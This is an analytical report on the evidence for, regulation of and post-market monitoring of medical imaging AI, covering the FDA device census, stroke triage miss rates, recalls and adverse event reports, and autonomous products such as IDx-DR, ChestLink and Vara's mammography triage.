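Neither source gives the share of scans that radiologists read with AI. PRAIM provides one of the few direct measurements, 40% of readings, but its sites had agreed to take part in a study. The older mammography software shows how much payment can affect use. Lehman and colleagues found that by 2012, 83% of screening mammograms in their network of American registries were digital and read with this software, despite little evidence for it.

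### The census of authorised devices

Evidence on patient outcomes is also scarce for today's products. In the August 2026 census of the FDA's AI devices, Lunde could link only 34 of 1,357 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial of patient outcomes. Radiology had by far the most devices, at 1,059, but only three had a registered trial. The reliability of these numbers depends on how the search worked.

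The researchers first ran an automated search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, combining device and manufacturer names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". They then used a second program to collect every identifier from ClinicalTrials.gov, the American trial register, that appeared in the FDA's public summaries. Finally, they looked for papers that cited those identifiers. The count of 34 includes only trials found through their device's FDA summary.

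This approach misses trials for several reasons:

- The FDA publishes a summary when it clears a device, so the summary can't mention a trial that begins afterwards.
- A manufacturer has no need to mention a foreign trial if it seeks clearance on the strength of a reader study.
- Trials in other countries' registers have no ClinicalTrials.gov identifier unless someone registers them twice. PRAIM, for example, is in the German register.

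The census almost certainly does not include MASAI, which ran only in Sweden, although the FDA has authorised the software used in the trial. By Lunde's count, 23 of the 34 trials took place only in the United States, ten were international, and one had no known location.

The count of three devices tested on patient outcomes is more reliable than the count of 34 devices with trials. Lunde counted a trial as testing patient outcomes only if its main endpoint was something like death, serious illness, disability or quality of life. MASAI's main endpoint was interval cancers, which Lunde would probably have classed as a surrogate. The Houston stroke trial measured disability, but its main endpoint was time to treatment. Adding both trials would increase the number of devices with trials but leave the number tested on patient outcomes at three.

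The share of clinically important products with a relevant trial is higher than 2.5%, though nobody has worked out by how much. The FDA's list includes measuring and image-cleaning software, for which a trial of survival would make little sense. Several entries can also be versions of one product. McNamara and colleagues found 140 clearances for 104 products. A trial of one version may be good evidence for the next, but the census would normally credit only one of them. The census's abstract also describes all 34 of its studies as prospective, although by its own count four had a retrospective design.

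Lunde blames the shortage partly on payment, because insurers that cover a device start paying once it is cleared, whether or not it helps patients. The old mammography software spread this way. Lunde proposes a trial after clearance that measures patient outcomes in at least 2,000 participants. That would probably be too few for stroke triage software, because treating patients a few minutes sooner reduces disability in only a small share of them.

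## Incident reports, recalls and use outside the label

Because so few trials measure patients' health, regulators depend on doctors and companies to report problems after a product is on sale. The clearest warning about imaging AI from these reports concerns stroke alerts.

### The FDA's letter on stroke software

On 11 April 2022, the FDA sent US health care providers a letter titled *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion*. It warned that providers might not know what triage software for blocked brain arteries was for, and that using it in other ways could lead to misdiagnosis, injury or death. The FDA cited "information from real-world use" but gave no cases or numbers.

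Viz.ai's ContaCT, now called Viz LVO, works much like Aidoc's program and shows a preview on the stroke specialist's phone. Its label requires the specialist to view the full images, evaluate the patient and talk to the treating physician before making any decision about care.

The FDA made five recommendations to providers:

- Never use a flag in place of an imaging physician's interpretation.
- Remember that a scan without a flag may still show a blockage.
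- Use the software to prioritise scans, which is where it can help.
- Recognise that every scan stays in the queue, and that a physician still interprets the unflagged ones.
- Find out which arteries the product was designed and tested for, and ask the manufacturer if the label leaves any doubt.

Most of this was already in the regulation or on the labels. The advice about arteries was harder to follow, because ContaCT's original indications mentioned only "a suspected large vessel occlusion". In October 2022 the FDA cleared a revision (reproduced by Innolitics) whose indications name the two stretches of artery the software analyses. The phone app now also displays the algorithm's limitations. The algorithm did not change, and Viz.ai submitted no new performance data.

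### Misses by vessel

In July 2023 the FDA added a study to its letter. The study, *Real-World Performance of Large Vessel Occlusion Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer-Aided Triage* (Kunst, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), tested two cleared products on consecutive stroke patients, each product at a different hospital. Hospital B's product was probably ContaCT, since the manufacturer's figures exactly match those in the FDA's 2018 summary.

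The results depend on which arteries are included. The internal carotid artery carries blood into the skull and feeds the middle cerebral artery, whose first stretch is called M1. The branches after it divides are called M2. Other arteries supply the front and back of the brain.

| Blockages counted | Missed at hospital A | Missed at hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's own test | 3.0% | 12.2% |
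| Internal carotid and M1 | 14.7% | 9.3% |
| The same, plus M2 | 31.5% | 23.6% |
| All the larger arteries studied | 40.1% | 40.6% |

For blockages in the carotid and M1, hospital B's product performed slightly better than its manufacturer's figure, while hospital A's performed clearly worse. Across all the arteries that might concern a stroke team, both products missed about four in ten blockages.

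Each row of the table includes the one above it, so the miss rate for M2 alone must be higher than the rate in the third row. In a prospective study of Viz LVO, *AI software detection of large vessel occlusion stroke on CT angiography* (2023), the software found all the blockages at the end of the carotid and 93% of those in M1, but only 49% of those in M2. *Evaluation of CINA® LVO artificial intelligence software* reports that CINA LVO found 87% of blockages in M1, 13% in the nearer part of M2 and none at the back of the brain.

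The original ContaCT algorithm measured how far the dye had filled the artery and sent an alert if the filled length was too short. Blockages farther along leave more of the artery filled, which may be why such a method misses these blockages.

The software produced no result for 79 of 704 scans at hospital A and 20 of 642 at hospital B. Viz.ai's 2018 test could exclude scans with metal artefacts, missing slices or badly timed dye, so its published accuracy does not cover them. A specialist who gets a message only when the software finds something can't tell whether no message means a negative result or a failed analysis.

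Kunst and colleagues judged the software against the original radiology report. A blockage that both the radiologist and the software overlooked did not count as a miss, so the true miss rates could be somewhat higher. The study also measured only the software and did not record what the stroke teams did with or without an alert.

### How an alert becomes a diagnosis

An alert is useful because it arrives before the radiologist's opinion. In the 2018 study, which Innolitics reproduces, ContaCT notified the specialist after an average of 7 minutes, whereas radiologists took 59 minutes to pass on the same finding. On average, a specialist in that study would have had an alert and a small preview for about 52 minutes before hearing from a radiologist. The typical gap may be different, because the averages come from only 44 patients whose blockage the software had detected. Most of the radiology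 reports did not record when the radiologist told the specialist.

Under the label, the specialist is supposed to fill that gap by reading the full scan. Suppose a specialist at home at night gets an alert about a patient in a small hospital an hour away. The alert fits the symptoms and the preview seems to show a blockage, so the specialist accepts the transfer without opening the full images. The label's wording cannot prevent this. A colleague who did open them might make the same decision at the same time, so the hospital would not notice any difference until an alert was wrong.

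The American College of Radiology (2023), whose members worked on the study with FDA researchers, said that phone alerts can bypass the radiologist and that the apps had carried little or no warning that the results were for triage only. It considered the risk greatest where no expert radiologist was available in real time, but did not estimate how often doctors had acted on an alert alone. In their 2025 review, *Automated Vessel Occlusion Software in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Aziz, Sriwastwa and colleagues still found a "surprising lack of information" about who uses these programs.

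The absence of an alert may be more dangerous. In 2018 the FDA reasoned that a blockage missed by the software posed "no risk compared to standard of care", because the ordinary workflow would continue. That is true only if doctors keep working the same way. If a specialist who used to open every stroke angiogram now waits for an alert, a patient whose blockage the software misses has to wait for the radiologist's report, which may come after the specialist would have opened the scan.

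*Duration and accuracy of automated stroke CT workflow* reports that radiologists were slower than the software but more accurate. Used alone, the software would have missed 11 blockages that were eligible for clot removal, eight of them in the M2 segment.

False alerts can also do harm. In a case published in *Radiology* in 2024, cleared software flagged a bleed in a patient whose final diagnosis was an ischaemic stroke, which is caused by a blockage. Clot-dissolving drugs can help with a blockage but are dangerous with a bleed, so a team that believed the alert might withhold the treatment the patient needed. The correct final diagnosis means that someone eventually overruled the software, but review contained the error only if that happened while the drugs could still help.

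#### Why the label is not enough

The FDA had listed use for diagnosis as a risk of triage software from the start and tried to address it through testing and labelling. But a doctor may read the label once, during training, and then receive alerts for years. The reading experiments also suggest that missing marks influence even experienced readers.

Here too, a hospital can't reserve the software for patients with blockages in the carotid or M1, because nobody knows which artery is blocked until someone has read the scan. It has to run the software on everyone and rely on doctors to remember that the absence of an alert doesn't rule out a blockage in another artery.

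The FDA can stop a company from promoting a device for a use it has not authorised, but American physicians may generally use a legally sold device outside its label when they judge that a patient needs it. Hospitals therefore largely decide whether a specialist must open the full scan before calling in the team. They may not be well prepared to make that decision. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025) cites a European Society of Radiology survey in which only 29% of respondents who used imaging AI said they were familiar with the European rules on devices and on monitoring them after sale.

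### Recalls

Lee, Kramer and colleagues searched the FDA's recall database for 950 AI devices in all specialties (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of them (6.3%) had been recalled, some more than once, for a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the share reported for 510(k) devices in general.

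96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year, so the 43% is not a new product's risk of being recalled. Many of the devices were also so new that any recall they had was bound to be early.

Lee and colleagues attributed 109 of the recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors. But the list of devices includes laboratory instruments and whole scanners, so most of these errors may not have involved an algorithm missing disease on an image.

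*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) separates the types of product better. It followed 903 devices to August 2024 and found that 43 (4.8%) had been recalled, after a median of 458 days.

| Devices | Number | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology | 692 | 30 (4.3%) |
| Software sold on its own, all specialties | 664 | 14 (2.1%) |
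| Software combined with hardware, all specialties | 239 | 29 (12.1%) |

Triage and detection programs are usually sold as software alone, so 2% is probably a better estimate of how often they are recalled than the often-quoted 6%. A low recall rate does not show that a program is accurate, because a program that misses half of all M2 blockages has no fault to correct if its label restricts it to M1 and the carotid.

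Both studies looked at whether clinical testing before sale makes a recall less likely. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation. Ren and colleagues found recalls for 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7% to 8% of the others. After they adjusted for other characteristics, the difference was much less certain. For devices with no information about a study, the estimated risk was 1.4 times as high, with an interval from 0.84 to 3.5.

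Ren and colleagues also concluded that usage problems were the most common trigger for recalls. This would matter a great deal for required review, but the evidence is thin. Of the 31 devices with a reported usage problem, 12 (39%) had been recalled, compared with 3.6% of the rest. However, the researchers recorded only whether anyone had ever reported such a problem for a device, not whether it led to the recall. One of their two sources was also manufacturers' own notices of corrective action. A company that recalls a product in the United States will often issue such a notice in Europe about the same fault, so some association between reported problems and recalls was almost inevitable.

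### Adverse event reports

American manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, and individual clinicians may do so voluntarily. The reports go into a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices.

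Almost two-thirds of the reports concerned two non-imaging products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Only two reports, one of a malfunction and one of an injury, were filed under the product code that covers ContaCT. The FDA had been worried enough about stroke software to write to providers across the country, but its main safety database contained almost no record of the problem.

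The reporting rules partly explain this. A manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. But a program with 88% sensitivity misses 12 in 100 blockages even when it works as described. Staff may reasonably see such a miss as a known limitation, and if a doctor wrongly took the lack of an alert for a negative result, they may see it as the doctor's mistake.

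The reports that do arrive are often incomplete. Babic and colleagues found that all 943 lacked the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% lacked information on whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for medical devices in general. These gaps make it hard to tell whether a radiologist had read the scan before something went wrong. Both reports classified as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor, and neither reporter blamed the device.

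#### What the numbers can't show

MAUDE doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a rate from it. If one program has ten reports after a million scans and another has two after 50,000, the second has the higher rate, but the database shows only the number of reports. Publicity also distorts the counts. A 2026 analysis of reports on a blood pressure treatment, *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension*, lists "stimulated reporting" among the database's weaknesses. A warning such as the FDA's stroke letter could bring in more reports even if the software had become no more dangerous.

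Errors that a radiologist corrects are even harder to find. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis of 266 reports on devices that use machine learning. Of these reports, 16% described harm and only 4% described near misses. If review works, errors caught in time should be common, so near misses are probably underreported. As the American College of Radiology told the FDA, a radiologist who disagrees with the software usually just writes a different opinion.

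The number of incident reports the FDA gets doesn't show what share of the software's misses radiologists catch. Suppose the software misses 120 of 1,000 blockages in a hospital network, and staff report one in 20 of the misses that harm a patient. If radiologists find 60 of the 120 in time, the other 60 patients are harmed and the FDA gets about three reports. In a network six times as large, the software would miss 720 blockages. If radiologists there find 660 of them in time, 60 patients are still harmed and the FDA still gets about three reports, even though review caught 92% of the misses instead of half.

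Software updates also complicate the count. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which 44.9% of the FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had changed software version. They want each incident report to include the version, the software's output, what the user did in response and, where possible, how many patients the device had been used on.

A hospital can also count errors without waiting for incident reports. Kunst and colleagues compared the software's output with the radiology reports for consecutive stroke patients, so they knew how many patients had been checked, a total that MAUDE lacks. To measure review as well, a hospital would have to record when a radiologist or stroke specialist first opened the full scan and whether the team had already acted.

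## Imaging AI authorised to work without a specialist's review

Incident reports cannot show what care would be like if no specialist had to review the images. Regulators have authorised a few products to work that way, and the terms of authorisation show what they accept in place of review. The first was IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which the FDA authorised through De Novo classification on 11 April 2018. It checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retina's blood vessels and can eventually cause blindness. Eye specialists normally interpret these photographs, but IDx-DR works without their review.

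### What IDx-DR may do

A clinic employee takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to a server. Within minutes, the software reports whether it found more than mild retinopathy, or that the images are too poor to judge. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative one should have another test in a year. Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* explains that a primary care clinic can do the test itself because no specialist has to review the result.

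According to the FDA documents that Innolitics reproduces, the software is only for adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy and no visual symptoms, and it works with only one camera model. The label includes a warning that the software does not test for glaucoma or any other eye disease. If the software gives no result even after drops have widened the patient's pupils, the patient may have serious disease and should see an eye specialist.

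Unlike software that marks fractures or tumours, IDx-DR has no reader to test, so its special controls concentrate on the software and on the person holding the camera:

- The company must measure the software's accuracy under the conditions in which clinics will use it.
- It must show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera.
- It must provide a training programme and test whether the training works.
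- It must have a protocol defining which technical changes could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
- The label must warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis and that follow-up care is critical.

### The trial behind the authorisation

The company enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed an eye before and received one four-hour training session. After the software gave its result, a professional photographer dilated the patient's pupils and took wider images with a different camera. Three expert readers graded these images without knowing the software's result. The test was demanding because the experts had better images than the software did.

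Complete results were available for 819 patients. The software detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and correctly passed 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. The minimums set in advance were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.9% to 92.9%, so the true sensitivity could be a little below the minimum. The 25 patients it missed had milder grades of retinopathy, but one had swelling near the centre of the retina, which can threaten sight.

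A specialist would still examine the 238 patients with positive results, 29% of the total. Nobody would check the 581 negative results, of which 4.3% were wrong. The FDA accepted these misses partly because retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next test has another chance to find it, whereas a stroke needs treatment too soon to rely on a later test.

The FDA also reasoned that patients should continue to see an eye specialist, who would catch some of the missed cases. This argument is weaker, because the main benefit the FDA expected was access to screening for people who weren't getting it. Patients who never see an eye specialist gain the most from the software, but they have no specialist visits at which a missed case could be caught.

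### When the alternative is no examination

Many people with diabetes never have the recommended eye examination. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) randomised 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at an American diabetes centre to either an AI examination during their clinic visit or a referral to an eye specialist with an explanation of why the examination mattered. The FDA had not authorised the software for patients this young.

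All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months. The AI group's completion rate is unsurprising, since the test took place on the spot. The follow-up rate is more informative. Of the 25 patients who received a positive result from the software, 16 (64%) went on to see an eye specialist.

Wolf and colleagues compare this 64% with the 22%, but the 64% applies only to patients who had just heard that they might have eye disease. Specialists saw almost the same number of patients, 16 from the AI group and 18 from the referral group, but the AI changed which patients went. None of the 18 in the referral group had retinopathy. Measured against a retina specialist's review of the images, the AI had a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of its 25 positive results were correct.

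Attendance can affect how many patients are diagnosed more than accuracy does. Suppose that 100 patients at a clinic have retinopathy. If only 22 see an eye specialist, and specialists never miss the disease, 22 get a diagnosis. If software with 87% sensitivity tests all 100, and 64% of those it flags then see a specialist, about 56 get a diagnosis.

The trial did not include the arrangement that required review would produce, in which staff photograph the eyes at the clinic and a human grader reads the images remotely. The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, gives some idea of the difference. Researchers randomised 275 patients, all judged by an AI system to need referral, to hear the result immediately or after a human had graded the images. Of those told immediately, 51.5% attended the referral,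 compared with 39.6% of those told after human grading.

The difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but this trial comes closer than any other to measuring how much benefit is lost by waiting for a human reading. An immediate result helps because patients are still in the clinic when the software finishes. Breast screening would gain little in this way, since women usually go home before anyone reads their mammograms.

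Faster results do not ensure that patients attend follow-up. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes an American cohort in which 35.5% of patients attended follow-up within three months when AI assisted the human graders, compared with 12% without AI.

### Specialists' time in Bangladesh

In *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) tested whether the same software saves specialists' time at an eye clinic in Bangladesh that had three specialists and far more patients than it could see. Eligible patients with diabetes had the AI test whichever day they came. On 51 randomly chosen days, those with a negative result could finish their visit without seeing a specialist, and on the other 54, the specialists saw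 everyone.

On the AI days, the clinic completed 1.59 visits by patients with diabetes for each hour a specialist worked, compared with 1.14 on the other days, a 40% increase. Across all patients, including those without diabetes, the increase was 21%.

The specialists worked at the same speed with and without AI, seeing 1.12 patients with diabetes an hour both on the AI days (858 in 763 hours) and on the other days (920 in 819 hours). The whole gain came from 331 patients whose visits ended with the software's result. The patients who took their places tended to have more complicated eye disease. However, the clinic did not schedule more treatments per day (0.61 with AI and 0.70 without), so the trial doesn't show that more people got the care they needed.

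This kind of saving is impossible if a specialist must review every image. It also depended on the clinic's queue, since a clinic that sees patients by appointment would gain only if it booked more patients. Michael Abramoff, who founded the company that makes the software, led this trial and co-authored the American one.

### ChestLink and chest X-rays

European companies have obtained certificates for more limited autonomous use, in which the software reports only normal images. ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the first in 2022. Its CE mark shows that it meets EU requirements for class IIb devices, the second-highest risk class.

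The software may report a chest X-ray on its own only if it finds no abnormality and its confidence is high. A radiologist reads all the others, so a person still makes every diagnosis of disease. Oxipit first runs the software on a hospital's past X-rays and reports to see how many it could have reported alone. The company claims that the software can handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting.

In its summary of a Finnish study, Oxipit reports that ChestLink had a sensitivity of 99.8% and a specificity of 36.4% on 9,579 X-rays from primary care. Doctors agreed that 4,644 were normal. ChestLink would therefore have cleared about 1,690 normal X-rays, or 18% of the total, along with about ten abnormal ones. Oxipit says the software missed no critical findings.

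Use has been limited, and the best figures come from Oxipit's own customers. At the Šeškinė clinic in Lithuania, ChestLink clears about 80% of the X-rays taken for occupational health checks, and the examining doctor can proceed at once. This share is much higher than in a hospital because most people who have such checks are healthy. Oxipit reports that even at this clinic, payment rules still require radiologists to sign off every report.

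Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands found that the software could report 15% to 20% of its chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 99.9%. The hospital takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, and each one needs three or four minutes to read. Reporting that share without a radiologist would save roughly 170 to 310 hours a year. But the hospital has not switched to autonomous reporting, because a physician must still validate the results. Oxipit attributes this rule to Dutch medical law and the EU's AI Act. The Act does not require a physician to read each image, so Dutch law is the more likely obstacle.

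British law also rules out autonomous reporting. The regulations on medical radiation require a human operator to sign the final report, according to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026). A European certificate lets a company sell software for autonomous use, but national law and payment rules determine whether a hospital can use it that way.

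### How many normal X-rays could software report?

Louis Plesner, a radiologist in Copenhagen, has led two of the most careful studies of this question. Both applied commercial software to old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the result. In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), three chest radiologists classified 1,529 X-rays from four Danish hospitals as normal or abnormal.

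The software missed 10 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including one of the 617 with critical findings. The radiologists' original reports had missed 6.5% of the critical ones. But the software avoided most misses by cautiously sending nearly every X-ray to a radiologist. It could confidently clear only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the whole set.

The radiologists also left more than a quarter of all abnormalities out of their original reports. Some of these may have been old or trivial changes that they had no reason to mention, so the comparison is fairer for critical findings.

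The second study relaxed the definition of normal to include minor, harmless findings and tested different thresholds on 1,961 X-rays. RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024) reports that the software could clear between 24.5% and 52.7% of the unremarkable X-rays while keeping its sensitivity at 98% or more. If those figures correspond to the study's strictest and loosest thresholds, 99.9% and 98% sensitivity, the loosest would clear about 206 more unremarkable X-rays than the strictest and miss about 24 more abnormal ones, or one additional miss for about every nine X-rays the radiologist no longer has to read.

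When Plesner's team set the software to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists had, its misses were more serious on average. Plesner suggested that radiologists pay more attention to what matters for the particular patient, which the software has no information about. Software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist would therefore need a higher sensitivity than radiologists to be equally safe.

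*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of this kind. The table gives results for seven of them, recalculated from the counts in the review.

| Where the X-rays came from | Cleared as normal | Abnormal X-rays among those cleared | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals (Plesner and colleagues) | 130 of 1,529 (9%) | 10 (77 per 1,000) | 0.9% |
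| British hospitals | 583 of 3,887 (15%) | 13 (22 per 1,000) | 0.4% |
| Dutch hospitals | 885 of 1,670 (53%) | 18 (20 per 1,000) | 8.0% |
| Korean health checks | 2,526 of 5,887 (43%) | 18 (7 per 1,000) | 2.8% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 936,252 of 1.31 million (71%) | 749 (0.8 per 1,000) | 3.8% |
| Preventive checks in Moscow | 315,491 of 575,549 (55%) | 290 (0.9 per 1,000) | 0.1% |
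| Indian health system | 1,010,825 of 1.01 million (99.8%) | 1,011 (1.0 per 1,000) | 33% |

The numbers in the third column look best where few people are ill. The Indian program was wrong on only one in 1,000 of the X-rays it cleared, yet it missed a third of the abnormal ones. A hospital considering autonomous reporting needs both figures.

The Moscow result, from Vasilev and colleagues' own study, should also be treated with caution. The review reports no false positives for the software and counts 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although it gives the usual prevalence as 1% to 20%. The most likely explanation is that the study counted every X-ray the software did not clear as a correct detection. If only 5% were abnormal, the 290 misses would be about 1% of the abnormal X-rays, ten times the share in the table.

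Vasilev and colleagues conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice. But only two of the 11 studies were prospective, and by their own count only the Moscow study took place under real-world conditions.

### Vara and mammograms

On 2 September 2026 Vara announced a class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage of mammograms. In organised screening programmes, the software may report an examination it classifies as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The announcement, reproduced in VI Partners' *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), describes the software as the first breast AI certified to report examinations as normal without a radiologist. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms.

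Vara presents its PRAIM study as important evidence for the CE certificate, but The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out that radiologists read every mammogram in PRAIM. It adds that Vara has not said which organisation assessed the product.

Vara has not announced what share of examinations the software will close or how many cancers it may miss. PRAIM allows a rough estimate. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal in that study. If a programme screened 10,000 women and closed that share of examinations, it would lose one or two of the roughly 57 cancers that radiologists would otherwise have found. This assumes the rate at which PRAIM's radiologists, working without AI, found cancers in tagged examinations. The programme would also avoid 11,400 of 20,000 readings, not counting consensus meetings. The certified version may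 use a different threshold, and the estimate leaves out cancers that the radiologists missed too.

#### Monitoring in place of reading

According to Vara, the certificate depended on a monitoring system called ATMON. The system sets the threshold at each site and tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall rates. If these move outside fixed limits, the site goes back to having radiologists read everything.

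Such a system should detect some problems quickly. If a new mammography machine shifts the AI's scores, the share of examinations it classifies as normal will change within days. Missed cancers are much harder to detect. A site that screens 2,000 women a month and finds 6 cancers per 1,000 will find about 12 a month, but the count will often be 9 or 15 by chance. If the software began to report two examinations with cancer as normal each month, the drop in the detection rate would be hard to distinguish from chance for a long time. Interval cancers would be a more direct sign, but they take a year or two to appear.

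No screening programme has to adopt autonomous triage. Vara does not expect immediate adoption, which will depend on national guidelines. The company describes ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires, but that requirement will not apply to AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028, according to The Next Web, so the postponement the European Commission proposed in 2025 has gone through.

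### Tuberculosis screening

In tuberculosis screening, software may replace the human reader for positive results as well as negative ones. The World Health Organization advised in 2021 that programmes may use software instead of people to interpret chest X-rays for tuberculosis in anyone aged 15 or over. The recommendation is conditional, so countries can decide whether it suits their circumstances.

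A chest X-ray that is positive for tuberculosis leads to a laboratory test, usually on sputum, before a diagnosis. That test checks the positive result better than a radiologist's review would, because it looks for the bacteria directly. As with retinopathy, many of the places with the most disease have few specialists to read the images. Even Warren Gefter, who argued against autonomous chest X-ray reading at the RSNA's 2025 debate, said that AI does well at reading X-rays for tuberculosis in poor areas where the disease is common (AuntMinnie's *Is AI ready for autonomous reads of chest x-rays?*).

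### The position in the United States

The FDA appears not to have authorised any radiology software for autonomous use by early December 2026. The labels of comparable American products still require review. MammoSightAI, for example, flags suspicious mammograms so that radiologists can read them first. Its label, reproduced by Innolitics, makes the radiologist responsible for reviewing each examination.

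The American products that come closest to taking over a radiologist's reporting are programs that draft the report. One of these, Aidoc's First Read, writes preliminary text for chest X-rays and now has the same Breakthrough status that Harrison.ai has. AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI* reports that Aidoc intends the radiologist to keep oversight and final approval.

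### Objections to autonomous use

Opponents worry that the software will miss conditions it isn't designed to detect. In their 2020 letter to the FDA, the American radiology societies wrote that autonomous AI would have to identify secondary findings and take account of context, AuntMinnie reported. IDx-DR doesn't meet the first requirement, since it doesn't check for glaucoma. Its defenders can reply that a patient who would not have visited an eye specialist loses nothing, provided the negative result doesn't persuade them to skip a visit they would otherwise have made.

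ChestLink looks for a wide range of abnormalities, so the objection about context matters more. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. They propose letting the referring doctor ask a radiologist to review any X-ray the software has reported as normal. This helps only if the doctor recognises that a normal result may not be enough.

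#### Drift

If a program's accuracy drifts, for instance after a change of equipment, a supervising radiologist may notice odd marks, but nobody checks the X-rays that autonomous software reports on its own. Gefter argued that autonomous use would need a reliable way to detect such changes continuously, and that none exists.

Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of the closed X-rays. This would work, but the sample has to be large. If one closed X-ray in 1,000 is abnormal, radiologists would expect to find five in a sample of 5,000. If the error rate doubled, they would expect ten, which is barely enough to distinguish a real change from chance. A large hospital group could read that many, but a small clinic would need to pool its results with others.

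Hospitals may not be able to rely on manufacturers to monitor AI tools after sale. Fergus Gleeson, a radiologist at Oxford, told a European congress in March 2026 that developers' monitoring did not work well (AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?* (2026)).

#### Liability

Gleeson also expected the user, not the company, to be responsible if someone acts on an algorithm's output and something goes wrong. The labels of most imaging AI also assign responsibility to the user. Nash and colleagues find it hard to see how this could apply to autonomous software, because the hospital's radiologists never see the image. Some would hold the manufacturer responsible and others the hospital that installed the product, and British law has not settled the question. Leiden is working on rules for insurance, overriding the software and recording its decisions,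 but a hospital cannot settle the law by itself.

#### Effects on radiologists

Removing normal X-rays from radiologists' lists would leave them with harder X-rays to read. Nash and colleagues warn that radiologists could tire faster and, after seeing few normal images, become less sure of what normal looks like. Trainees also need normal images to learn from. Hospitals could return a random selection of the removed X-rays to the lists and use the same selection to check for drift, but reading them would use up some of the time saved.

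#### What patients want

The survey evidence is thin, and the results depend on how researchers ask the question. Nash and colleagues report a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. They attribute it to the Royal College of Radiologists but cite an American journal article on patients' views, so it is unclear who the respondents were.

People who have had an autonomous test are much more positive. In the American trial, 85% of the young people in the AI group said they would be likely to choose an AI eye examination next time, compared with 57% for a visit to an eye specialist. In Bangladesh, all 331 patients whose visits ended with the software's result were satisfied with getting it from an AI system.

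Those answers don't show that patients would accept autonomous AI in general, because these patients had agreed to take part and had avoided a long wait or another appointment. A test for one eye disease is also easier to accept than a mammogram that no radiologist reads. But a survey about autonomous AI in the abstract leaves out the benefit patients would weigh against the risk.

In an informal poll by the Radiological Society of North America's conference newspaper, 68.4% of respondents agreed with Gefter that AI was not ready to read chest X-rays alone.

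### Why this is not a controlled comparison

Comparing the 78-point rise in completed eye examinations with the few minutes that a stroke alert saves does not isolate the effect of required review, because the two kinds of tool differ in many other ways. IDx-DR tests people without symptoms for a slow disease, and its trial compared it with a referral that most patients did not follow up. A stroke patient is already in hospital, and a physician will read the scan with or without the software.

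Regulators authorised autonomous use where a missed finding does the least immediate harm, or where the software finalises only the most clear-cut cases. Good results from these tools are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the FDA removed the review condition from software for brain bleeds or lung nodules.

The gain in completed eye examinations also combines two changes, because patients were examined on the spot and no specialist reviewed the results. Completion would probably also have been close to 100% if a remote grader had read the photographs while the patient waited. To isolate the effect of review, a trial would have to give both groups the same software in the same setting and have a specialist check the results in only one group.
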